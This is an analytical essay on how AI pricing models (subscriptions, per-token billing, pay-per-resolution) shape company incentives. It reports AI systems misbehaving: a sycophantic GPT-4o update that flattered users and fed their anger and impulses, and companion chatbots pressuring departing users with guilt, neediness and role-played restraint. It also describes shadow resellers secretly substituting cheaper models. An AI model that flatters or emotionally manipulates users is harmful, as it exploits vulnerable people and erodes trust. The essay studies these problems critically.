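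Anthropic then announced that from 15 June it would charge for other automated use at metered rates and give individual subscribers a monthly credit of $20 to $200 towards it, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. This effectively raises the price for heavy users but might benefit everyone else, since a company that loses money on a few subscribers has to recover it from the rest or tighten everyone's limits.

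Limits also rise when computing is plentiful. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits and ending a reduction at peak hours after securing a new data centre. This complicates the zero-revenue argument. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing whether or not customers stay. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, an extra question costs almost nothing, so cutting a subscriber's use saves little. The incentive to ration is strongest when demand exceeds capacity, as it has for much of this year.

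All these limits were public, but public limits can still be hard to understand. In August, in a post that had 5.4 million views, Anthropic announced a permanent 25% rise in Claude Code's weekly limits from 14 September. In the same thread, it said this was a 17% cut from the current level, because a temporary 50% boost was ending. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) shows that both figures are right. If the standard limit was 100, the boost had raised it to 150, and the new limit is 125.

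Anthropic advertised its Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro, but those multiples applied to a five-hour session, and a separate weekly cap also limited use. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026) describes a class action filed in September, whose lawyers argue that customers had to click through several links to learn this. According to one widely shared post, the $200 plan gave only 1.7 times the weekly use of the $100 plan. At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the plans Max and Ultra, removing the multiples from the names but leaving the weekly limits unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

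OpenAI's limits are no easier to follow. In November it admitted that it had been deducting too little from users' allowances for its new GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, it said, people would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol, so the same allowance covers about 29% less work on Astra and 20% less on Sol. OpenAI gave subscribers a one-off reset and didn't charge them for the use it had failed to deduct. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* accepts that the mistake may have been innocent but argues that it shows how hard it is to judge whether an AI subscription is good value.

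Companies can also save money by changing which model answers. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending difficult questions from Free and Go users to its stronger reasoning models, and made the cheapest model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI disclosed this in its release notes. Few of those users will have looked there. The Decoder points out that reasoning models can take minutes to answer and that most people don't want to wait, so the change may have pleased many users. But someone who needed the slower answer and didn't know to ask for it was worse off. The default for both plans is now GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and lowest-cost model in its family.

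### Reductions that subscribers can't see

Subscribers know when they hit a usage limit, but slightly worse answers are much harder to notice. Hidden reductions in quality are therefore a more worrying way to save money than limits are, and they are also harder to prove.

Companies can switch models without the user noticing. In September 2025, ChatGPT began moving emotional and sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even for paying users who had chosen a different one. Nield (2025) reports in *Felle kritiek op OpenAI* that users couldn't turn this off and often couldn't tell when it happened. OpenAI said the reason was safety, which is plausible given the messages involved, and nothing suggests that it was trying to save money. But a company could use the same mechanism to do so.

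Anthropic has denied cutting quality to save computing, stating in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The postmortem attributes several weeks of worse answers that August and September to three bugs. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the problems users were reporting.

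Something similar happened in spring 2026, but this time two of the three causes were deliberate product decisions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in March the company lowered the model's default thinking level from high to medium, because long waits could make the program appear frozen. Later that month, a bug made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Its usual tests had shown no problem, but broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

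The account is detailed, and Anthropic's explanation is believable. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, which makes it less likely to have been a deliberate way to save computing. But shorter thinking and shorter answers both cut costs under a flat fee. Quality can therefore fall without anyone intending it if changes that save computing keep passing tests that miss small drops in quality.

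Anthropic told users it had reduced the default thinking time and showed them how to change it back, but most left it at medium. The company restored the higher default in April after complaints, so disclosure seems to have helped mainly by giving the minority who cared something specific to object to.

Researchers have tried to detect outright model substitution, in which a provider bills for one model and secretly uses a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard when the customer sees only text. A dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer them with the model it billed for, or use the cheaper model for only some requests. The paper discusses secure hardware that could prove which model ran, but providers would have to adopt it.

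The clearest evidence of substitution concerns shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. An API is an interface that lets developers' software use a model, usually at metered prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints, some of them different models from the same reseller, with a fingerprinting tool that asks a model set questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven failed. Two of the resellers sold models as GPT-5 that behaved more like the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Some sellers will therefore cheat when customers can't check, but resellers have much less reputation to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, so these results are weak evidence about the labs themselves.

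Detection is improving. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any randomness setting. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 tests it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model for one request in ten. However, it was tested on Qwen and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can't run Claude or GPT-6.2 to work out what those models are likely to write, so they have no equivalent check for the most popular assistants.

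### Charging by the token

Metered pricing reverses the incentive, because each extra token earns the company money. The Claude Code episode shows the difference. Anthropic describes its Opus 4.7 model as "quite verbose", which made it better at hard problems but also produced more tokens. Anthropic pays for those tokens under a flat plan, while customers pay for them through the API. The word limits applied to Claude Code and related products but not to the API. There are innocent reasons for this, since API customers write their own instructions, but it also matches the incentive each pricing model creates.

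A provider could also overcount the tokens. Models can split the same text in different ways, so "insurance" might be one token or two, such as "insur" and "ance". The customer sees the word and the provider reports the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) sets out the problem with a simple formula:

revenue = price per token × number of tokens reported

A company that reports two tokens instead of one for a word doubles its revenue from that word, and the customer can't see how many tokens the model actually generated. The paper shows that this incentive exists, but not that any company has acted on it.

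This kind of cheating is easier to catch than a small fall in quality. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test in which an independent auditor sends a provider a series of requests and keeps a running score based on the token counts it reports. If the provider is honest, the score has no tendency to rise, just as a gambler has no expected gain from fair bets, and the chance that it ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 5%. The test caught overcounting after fewer than about 70 responses, while keeping the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5%.

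Auditing the count doesn't help when the model really did write more than the job needed. The main check in that case is competition, which seems to be working at present. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. If the 40% includes that price cut, the model also needed about a quarter fewer tokens per task. A company would make that change if it feared losing customers, but not if it cared only about selling more tokens this month.

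### When the threat of leaving works

Businesses that pay by the token are well placed to notice poor value and switch to a rival, since a large customer has the resources to measure what each finished task costs with different models.

Heavy subscribers have some of the same power. Anthropic planned to remove its strongest consumer model, Claude Fable 5, from its subscription plans. In July it partly backed down, keeping the model for Max and Team Premium subscribers at half the usual limit, while Pro and Team Standard users had to pay by the token after a one-time $100 credit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* attributes the compromise to competition, especially from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI said performed similarly at a third of the cost. The highest-paying subscribers kept the most access, although they were probably also the most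 expensive to serve. This departs from the simple table, perhaps because a $200 subscriber is worth keeping even at a high cost, or because developers influence which tools their employers buy.

Renewal protects ordinary subscribers much less. Suppose an assistant handles 80% of a subscriber's requests well, and a cheaper model would handle 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the subscriber would need to judge about 2,900 requests before the change and another 2,900 after it. At 20 requests a day, that would take almost ten months, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

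Even that depends on the user being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asked for help with an insurance appeal can't judge the answer until the insurer replies, and will have paid for at least one more month by then.

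## Do subscriptions reward keeping users dependent?

People renew a subscription when another month seems worth more than the fee. Even if they can judge an assistant's answers perfectly, it may seem worth the fee because they have never learned to manage without it. The company earns the same $20 whether they renew for that reason or because the assistant helps them.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the optimistic case that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more and will "subscribe for the long haul". That seems right, but a renewal doesn't show that the user was helped. In the insurance example, leaving the dispute unfinished could also increase renewals.

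### What each side builds up

Over time, a company that sells subscriptions gains subscribers, their habit of using the product and a stored history of their conversations. Users hope to improve their health, skills and savings, and to solve some problems for good. The company's gains and its users' gains often grow together, but either can grow without the other.

Suppose someone overspends every month and pays $20 a month for an assistant that helps with it. Roughly speaking, they renew if:

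value of next month's help + cost of leaving > fee

One version of the assistant teaches them to budget. After six months they can manage alone, so further help is worth only $5 a month to them, and avoiding the hassle of cancelling is worth another $5. They cancel, having paid $120. A second version works out each month's budget without explaining anything. Its help is still worth $30 a month to them, so they keep subscribing. After two years they have paid $480 and still can't budget on their own.

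The user of the second version makes no mistake in any single month. That version also isn't always worse, since many people would rather hand over their budget permanently, as others hand their taxes to an accountant. Dependence harms people when they would have preferred to learn, or when the help never fully solves the problem.

An assistant that remembers a user's debts and family circumstances gives better advice, but it is also harder to leave, because a rival would have to learn them from scratch. If retention rises after a company adds memory, users may be staying because the advice is better or because switching is harder.

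Because heavy use is costly under a flat fee, the ideal subscriber would hate to lose the assistant but would seldom open it.

### Dating services

When two people meet through a dating app and stay together, the app loses two subscribers. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, model matchmakers that choose how good their technology is, knowing that better matching makes customers leave sooner. In the model, when customers value the service highly, matchmakers with more power to set prices choose worse technology, because they lose a larger fee with each customer who leaves. Matchmakers also have a reason to keep members because they need existing members to attract new ones.

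Competition between dating apps helps users, since a rival with better matching can win customers. But it helps less when customers are patient. INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an article by two of the three researchers, explains that people in no hurry will settle for a cheaper, less effective service.

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, works out which matches a profit-seeking monopoly would suggest. The following example uses the model's logic with invented numbers. Everyone agrees on which partners are most desirable. To a desirable user, an equally desirable partner is worth $400 and a less desirable one $200. The app charges $50 a month and suggests one person a month.

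If the app suggests the right partner immediately, it earns $50. If it gives the user only a 25% chance of meeting such a partner each month, the user searches for four months on average and pays $200. They can still expect to end up $200 ahead ($400 minus the fees), the same as if they settled for a less desirable partner now, so they are just willing to keep turning those partners down and paying. On average, the app makes an extra $150 at the user's expense, and the user waits three months longer.

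An app that could charge this user $400 at the start would have no reason to delay, so it would suggest the right partner in the first month, though it would also keep the whole value of the match. Gieselmann suggests several reasons apps don't charge this way. People are reluctant to pay large sums upfront, Apple caps in-app purchases at $999.99, and an app with many kinds of users may have to offer them all the same price. Some users also overestimate their own desirability and expect a short search, much as gym members expect to exercise more than they do.

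Two further results matter for AI companies. An ad-funded matchmaking app can also profit from delaying good matches, so replacing ads with a modest monthly fee wouldn't remove the problem. Better data about users makes the delay more profitable, because a company can hold back good matches only if it can identify them.

There is much less evidence that real matchmakers do this. Wu and Padmanabhan report that a recruiting firm tried out less effective technology after an executive complained that its existing technology satisfied clients faster than the sales team could replace them. This is one anecdote, and they say they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor service. They also cite a survey of 500 dating-app users in which 36% said they had found a relationship of at least six months through an app.

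They suggest charging a commission, or a large upfront fee where a commission is impractical. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* quotes the matchmaker Selective Search, which sells a fixed number of introductions and tells customers that most of its rivals have an incentive to keep them paying. That claim is a sales pitch, and a company that has already been paid has less reason to try hard. According to Gieselmann, related work by Antler and colleagues found that a matchmaker charging a single fee would invest in faster matching but not in better matches.

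Most ChatGPT users keep having new problems, so solving one doesn't end the subscription and may well encourage them to bring the next. The dating case applies better when someone subscribes for one purpose, such as passing an exam or quitting smoking. It probably applies best to loneliness, since a user who makes friends may stop needing a chatbot for company.

### OpenAI's measures before it had ads

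OpenAI showed no ads in ChatGPT until February 2026, so its earlier behaviour partly tests whether advertising is what makes a company pursue engagement. In August 2025, the company said its goal wasn't to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It said less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

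OpenAI had good reason to doubt that inference. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Developers train a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The results were good, but some expert testers thought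 the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users' ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said users had been more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention this result.

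So OpenAI withdrew within days a version that had passed the return test, which the company was still defending in August. A short A/B test can't show whether those users would have stayed for a year, and perhaps many would have tired of the flattery. This is the problem with using return visits to measure lasting welfare, since a company usually has to choose between versions long before it could find out whether users stay.

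Public complaints forced a quick correction, but they worked less well on milder flattery, because OpenAI went back to a March version that Sam Altman also described as too sycophantic. Over that spring and summer, some users developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while using it. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. We can't tell from these figures how many would have been unwell anyway.

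In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and which outside psychiatrists judged safer, so the company was willing to make a change that some customers disliked. But when users complained that the new model was cold, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. One user had told Altman that people's strong bonds with GPT-4o were a measure of its success, and those bonds also gave people a reason to subscribe.

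In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. In December, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. These signals included the preferences that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic, despite earlier warnings from some staff. A person who worked on the model described the resulting jump in daily users as a "wow" bump. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training so that feedback wouldn't count for too much.

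### Was this pressure from subscriptions?

More daily users didn't bring OpenAI more money straight away, since most of them paid nothing and saw no ads. The company must have valued their use for some other reason.

One reason was that free users might subscribe later. Another was that growth helps a company raise money from investors. A third was that OpenAI already expected to earn money from free users in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* describes projections from early 2025, when fewer than 5% of users paid. In those projections, income from free users would start in 2026 and reach $25 billion by 2029, possibly from ads or commissions on shopping links, and subscriptions would bring in twice as much.

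OpenAI projects $100 billion of ad revenue for 2030, which depends on reaching 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that expects to sell ads in a few years has much the same reason to build a large, loyal audience as one that already sells them.

The GPT-4o episode therefore shows that a company can feel pressure to increase engagement even when it shows no ads. Subscriptions alone may not have produced that pressure, because the company also had possible future ads and investors' expectations to consider. Revenue may not have been the main cause of the episode either, since engineers who only wanted a better product might also have trained the model on what users liked.

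Anthropic has no ads, but it too needs subscribers to renew and investors to see growth. It depends less on consumers, which probably weakens this pressure without removing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its update without such a test. Neither company was selling ads at either time, so the difference must have come from something other than ads, such as research priorities.

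### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, provide a more direct test because some of them earn money only from paid upgrades. Earlier research found that such companions can relieve loneliness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

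The researchers had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure.

| App | How it earned money at the time | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Ads and paid upgrades | 59% |
| Talkie | Ads and paid upgrades | 57% |
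| Replika | Paid upgrades | 31% |
| Character.ai | Paid upgrades | 26.5% |
| Chai | Ads and paid upgrades | 13.5% |
| Flourish | Neither | 0% |

The five apps that charged users averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting that the user would miss something, and role-playing physical restraint.

Together, the three apps with ads used pressure in 43% of replies, and the two that relied on upgrades did so in 29%. But Chai, which had ads, had the lowest rate of the five, and six apps are far too few to separate the effect of ads from the apps' other differences. Flourish, a wellness app, used no pressure. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, so its result could reflect its aims as much as the fact that it doesn't charge users. The clearest finding is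 that an app without ads can still pressure users who want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pressuring replies came from deliberate instructions or emerged from training.

The researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral farewell sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer. Enjoyment explained none of the increases. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send extra messages after every tactic. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

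An extra minute or so of chat is a small harm. Whether such tactics drive customers away matters more for subscriptions. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one farewell from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Farewell | Extra messages in the chat experiment | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
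| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Role-played restraint | 1.59 | 74 |

The most effective tactic carried no detectable penalty. A company worried about cancellations might therefore drop the clumsy kinds of manipulation and keep the subtle one. But participants stated their intentions after a single message, and someone who hears "one more thing" every evening for a month may feel differently.

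*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests that making an AI only moderately relationship-seeking can also be good for business. Researchers adjusted how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions were about 6 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who talked to relationship-avoiding versions. The effect peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also wanted more companionship later, although this is only a correlation.

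Apps can also charge users for a bond they have already formed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on how much they could talk to their companions, which the researchers see as a way to charge for the relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that Replika and three other companion apps didn't make it clear how to cancel a subscription. All the apps it evaluated used in-app currencies, which make real spending harder to track.

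None of this research compares how well users fare under different revenue models. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) compared free, ad-funded and subscription versions of AI services and found that people favoured ads as a compromise between the other two. But it measured engagement and intentions to upgrade or downgrade, so its results show which model keeps customers and very little about whether staying benefits them.

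### Do people mostly keep paying for what helps them?

Subscriptions probably do reward keeping users dependent, but subscribers pay with their own money and can try a rival for the price of one month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that subscriber losses remained a problem for OpenAI in 2026. Dependence also isn't a sign of harm in itself, since people who depend on glasses every day are better off for wearing them.

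This is a good reply to the claim that subscriptions generally trap people, but it's less convincing for the minority whose judgement the product affects. Someone whose chatbot has persuaded them that they are a genius will gladly renew. The average subscriber's good sense doesn't protect these users, because a company can serve most customers well and still profit from a feature that harms a few.

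Heavy use is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot is harming its users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it for a month, in studies also described in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

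### Telling help from dependence

A company could learn a lot by recording whether users' problems improved as well as whether users kept subscribing. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to each of two versions of an assistant because they sleep badly, and the company checks on them six months later.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Now sleep better | 700 | 400 |
| Of these, still subscribe | 280 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
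| Still sleep badly | 300 | 600 |
| Of these, still subscribe | 150 (50%) | 420 (70%) |
| Total still subscribing | 430 | 580 |

Version B brings in $3,000 more a month at $20 per subscriber, even though 300 fewer people sleep better. A company that looked only at retention would choose it. People with an unsolved problem have more reason to stay with any version, so their higher renewal rate doesn't by itself prove that the product keeps them dependent. A product change is worrying when it raises retention while fewer people get better.

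A company could find such changes by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a year, much as Facebook has kept some users almost free of ads, and comparing both renewals and outcomes. It would also need to follow up with people who cancel, because many of its successes may be among them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. If it published those measurements alongside its return rates, outsiders could see whether the two rise and fall together.

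Independent researchers could pay a random half of a group of subscribers to stop using their assistant for three months. A shorter break could mislead, because people might struggle for the first few weeks either from losing a useful tool or from breaking a habit. If they were still coping worse after three months than the subscribers who kept the assistant, it was probably helping them. If they had recovered and were sleeping better, seeing more of their friends or managing their own budgets, it had probably been holding them back. The researchers could then stop the payments and see how many people subscribed again.

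## What happens when a business pays only for results?

A company that sells subscriptions can earn more when its users' problems last longer. Outcome-based pricing should remove that incentive. It is best established in customer service, where businesses pay software companies for each problem an AI agent resolves.

Zendesk and Salesforce sell such agents alongside their older software for managing customers. Sierra is a newer company founded by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, previously called Intercom, on 10 September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

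### What counts as a resolution

Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, which it counts when, after the agent's last answer, the customer either "confirms the answer was satisfactory" or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Twenty-four hours of silence from the customer is enough to count as a resolution. According to its help page, Fin bills even when customers are frustrated with an answer and leave. It doesn't bill if the agent notices the frustration and passes the customer to a human, or if the agent's last message was a question. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge.

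One of Fin's pricing rules is hard to defend. A business can have Fin collect some details before it connects a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving them, Fin still charges for a resolution, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

Zendesk bills only for conversations that its AI agent resolves. It waits 72 hours and checks that the agent "responded to a customer's question, and the customer did not request further assistance". A language model then reads the conversation to confirm that the request "was satisfactorily resolved". Zendesk calls conversations that pass this check Verified resolutions, while those that fail are Contained resolutions and are free. TechRadar reports that Zendesk described this as independent verification, but Zendesk's own model does the checking.

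Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, gives the company's three conditions:

- The session has "at least two turns of messages between the user and agent".
- The user's final feedback is "not explicitly negative".
- The session ends without the user "escalating to a human", or the final feedback is "explicitly positive".

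Two hours of silence in a chat, or ten minutes on a call, therefore counts as a resolution. At the launch, Salesforce promised not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president there, told Martin that the company can't see why someone closes a tab, so the promise covers only people who complain or ask for a human.

Sierra agrees with each business on what counts as a billable result. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists several, including a resolved conversation, a sale of something extra and a "saved cancellation", in which the agent persuades a customer to stay.

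| Seller | Price per resolution | If the customer leaves without a word | If the customer comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Billable after 24 hours, if the agent had given an answer | Charge cancelled, if it is the same conversation |
| Zendesk | On request | Billable after 72 hours, if Zendesk's model approves | Not billable if the customer follows up within 72 hours |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Billable after two hours (chat) or ten minutes (call) | The definition covers only a single session |
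| Sierra | Set in each contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### Why the sellers changed their methods

Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent helped. After criticism of that pricing, Salesforce (2025) introduced credits in May 2025, equivalent to ten cents for each action the agent took. It added pricing per resolution in July 2026 and still offers the other methods. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* says software companies are turning to outcome-based pricing to counter customers' worries about token costs, and expects haggling over how outcomes are defined.

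Fin used to charge for resolutions but now charges for "outcomes", a broader category. The company, then called Intercom, explained that its agent often did most of the work on a problem such as a disputed payment before handing over to a human for confirmation, in which case the company earned nothing. Fin now charges 99 cents for a handover that the business has set up in advance and $9.99 for identifying a promising sales lead. These services may be useful, but Fin can charge for them while the customer's problem remains unsolved.

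Zendesk has narrowed what it bills for. Under its 2024 rules, it counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if nobody responded for 72 hours. One buyer complained on Zendesk's forum that the company had counted a message sent outside business hours as a resolution. Zendesk stopped charging for those automatic replies in May 2026, and it says it introduced new categories partly because customers were unsure which results they were paying for.

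But Zendesk also broadened the success rate it reports, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). Suppose 45 of 100 conversations end in Verified resolutions and 15 in Contained ones. Zendesk would have reported a 45% resolution rate in April and would now report 60% for the same conversations.

### The case for paying by results

Paying only for results moves the cost of failure from the business to the seller. Salesforce claims that its agent has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, a business that paid $2 per conversation would spend $2.86 for each inquiry resolved. If the business instead paid $2 per resolution, Salesforce would bear the other 86 cents.

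The seller also has a reason to keep improving the agent. For a business with 100,000 conversations a month, each extra percentage point in the resolution rate earns Fin another $990 a month. Fin charges at most once per conversation and pays for the computing itself, so it gains nothing from longer conversations. Sierra also argues that companies that charge for each support worker using their software lose revenue when an AI agent replaces those workers. This is reasonable, but it is also a sales pitch against Sierra's older rivals.

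Businesses pay extra for this protection. At ten cents an action, an agent would have to take 20 actions to cost $2, so a business whose customers ask simple questions might spend less by paying per action, even though it would also pay for failed attempts.

### One refund, three interests

Suppose a shop owes a customer a $40 refund that hasn't arrived. The shop's AI agent tells the customer that refunds take up to ten working days, and the customer closes the chat. A day later, the company that sells the agent charges the shop 99 cents. If the refund is on its way, this suits everyone. The customer has an answer, and the shop hasn't had to pay a person perhaps $5 to give it.

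If the refund has failed, their interests diverge. The seller has its 99 cents and no reason to find out what happened. The shop has saved $4.01 on the conversation. It may lose the customer, but it also keeps the $40 if the customer gives up. If the customer returned to the same chat, Fin would cancel its charge. If they phoned the shop instead, the charge would presumably stand, and if they opened a new chat, the seller could earn another 99 cents.

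If the customer asks for a human, the seller loses its fee, so it has a reason to make a human hard to reach or to have the agent try once more first. The shop also wants to avoid the cost of a human. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) notes that when the transfer does happen, the customer often has to start again. The seller bears the cost of the failed attempt, but the customer isn't paid for the time it took.

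When a business pays an AI agent's seller only if the agent talks a customer out of cancelling, both companies have a financial interest in keeping customers who want to leave. Some customers will be glad of a discount they hadn't known about, but others will keep paying for something they don't use. Payment for extra sales has a similar problem to ads aimed at conversions, because a purchase that the customer regrets still counts.

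### The work that nobody pays for

Checking whether the $40 arrived would help the customer, but it brings the seller no extra income. This is a case of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Paying more for the measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by neglecting the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the other task matters enough, a fixed wage can be best, even when the employer can measure the first task well and the worker responds strongly to pay.

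If we leave out the worker's dislike of risk, their result for the best rate of pay comes down to:

best payment = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of hours lost on the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one.

Suppose the seller's staff can spend an hour reducing the number of conversations that reach a human. This produces ten more resolutions, worth $4 each to the shop, so B₁ is $40. An hour spent making sure that promised refunds arrive is worth $80 to the shop but produces no extra resolutions. If each extra hour on the first task takes a quarter of an hour from the second, the shop loses $20 worth of refund work, and the best payment is $40 − $20 = $20 an hour. That is $2 per resolution, half of what a resolution is worth to the shop. If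 each extra hour on the first task takes half an hour from the second, the best payment is zero.

The model supports a moderate price per resolution, better measurement of what happens afterwards, or both. It doesn't imply that businesses should go back to flat fees. A fixed wage works in the model because people will do some of each task without extra pay, whereas a software company on a flat fee has its own reasons to cut costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can help to give hard-to-measure tasks to someone else, so a separate firm could follow up with customers for a fixed fee.

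### Paying for quality when the model is hidden

The seller also chooses which model to use, and the buyer usually can't see which one it is. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, work out how to pay so that the seller prefers to use its best model. The buyer scores each piece of text automatically and pays according to the score.

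In the simplest version, the text either passes or fails, and the buyer pays only for a pass. With two models, the payment has to be at least:

payment for a pass = (cost of better model − cost of cheaper model) ÷ (pass rate of better model − pass rate of cheaper model)

Suppose the better model costs 3 cents per answer and passes 60% of the time, while the cheaper one costs 1 cent and passes 40% of the time. For the seller to have no reason to prefer the cheaper model, the business must pay at least 10 cents per passing answer, which is the 2-cent difference in cost divided by the 0.2 difference in pass rate. At that price, the seller expects to make 3 cents per answer with either model, and Saig and colleagues assume it then picks the better one. If the cheaper model passes 55% of the time, the minimum payment rises to 40 cents, because a pass is then weaker evidence that the seller used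 the better model.

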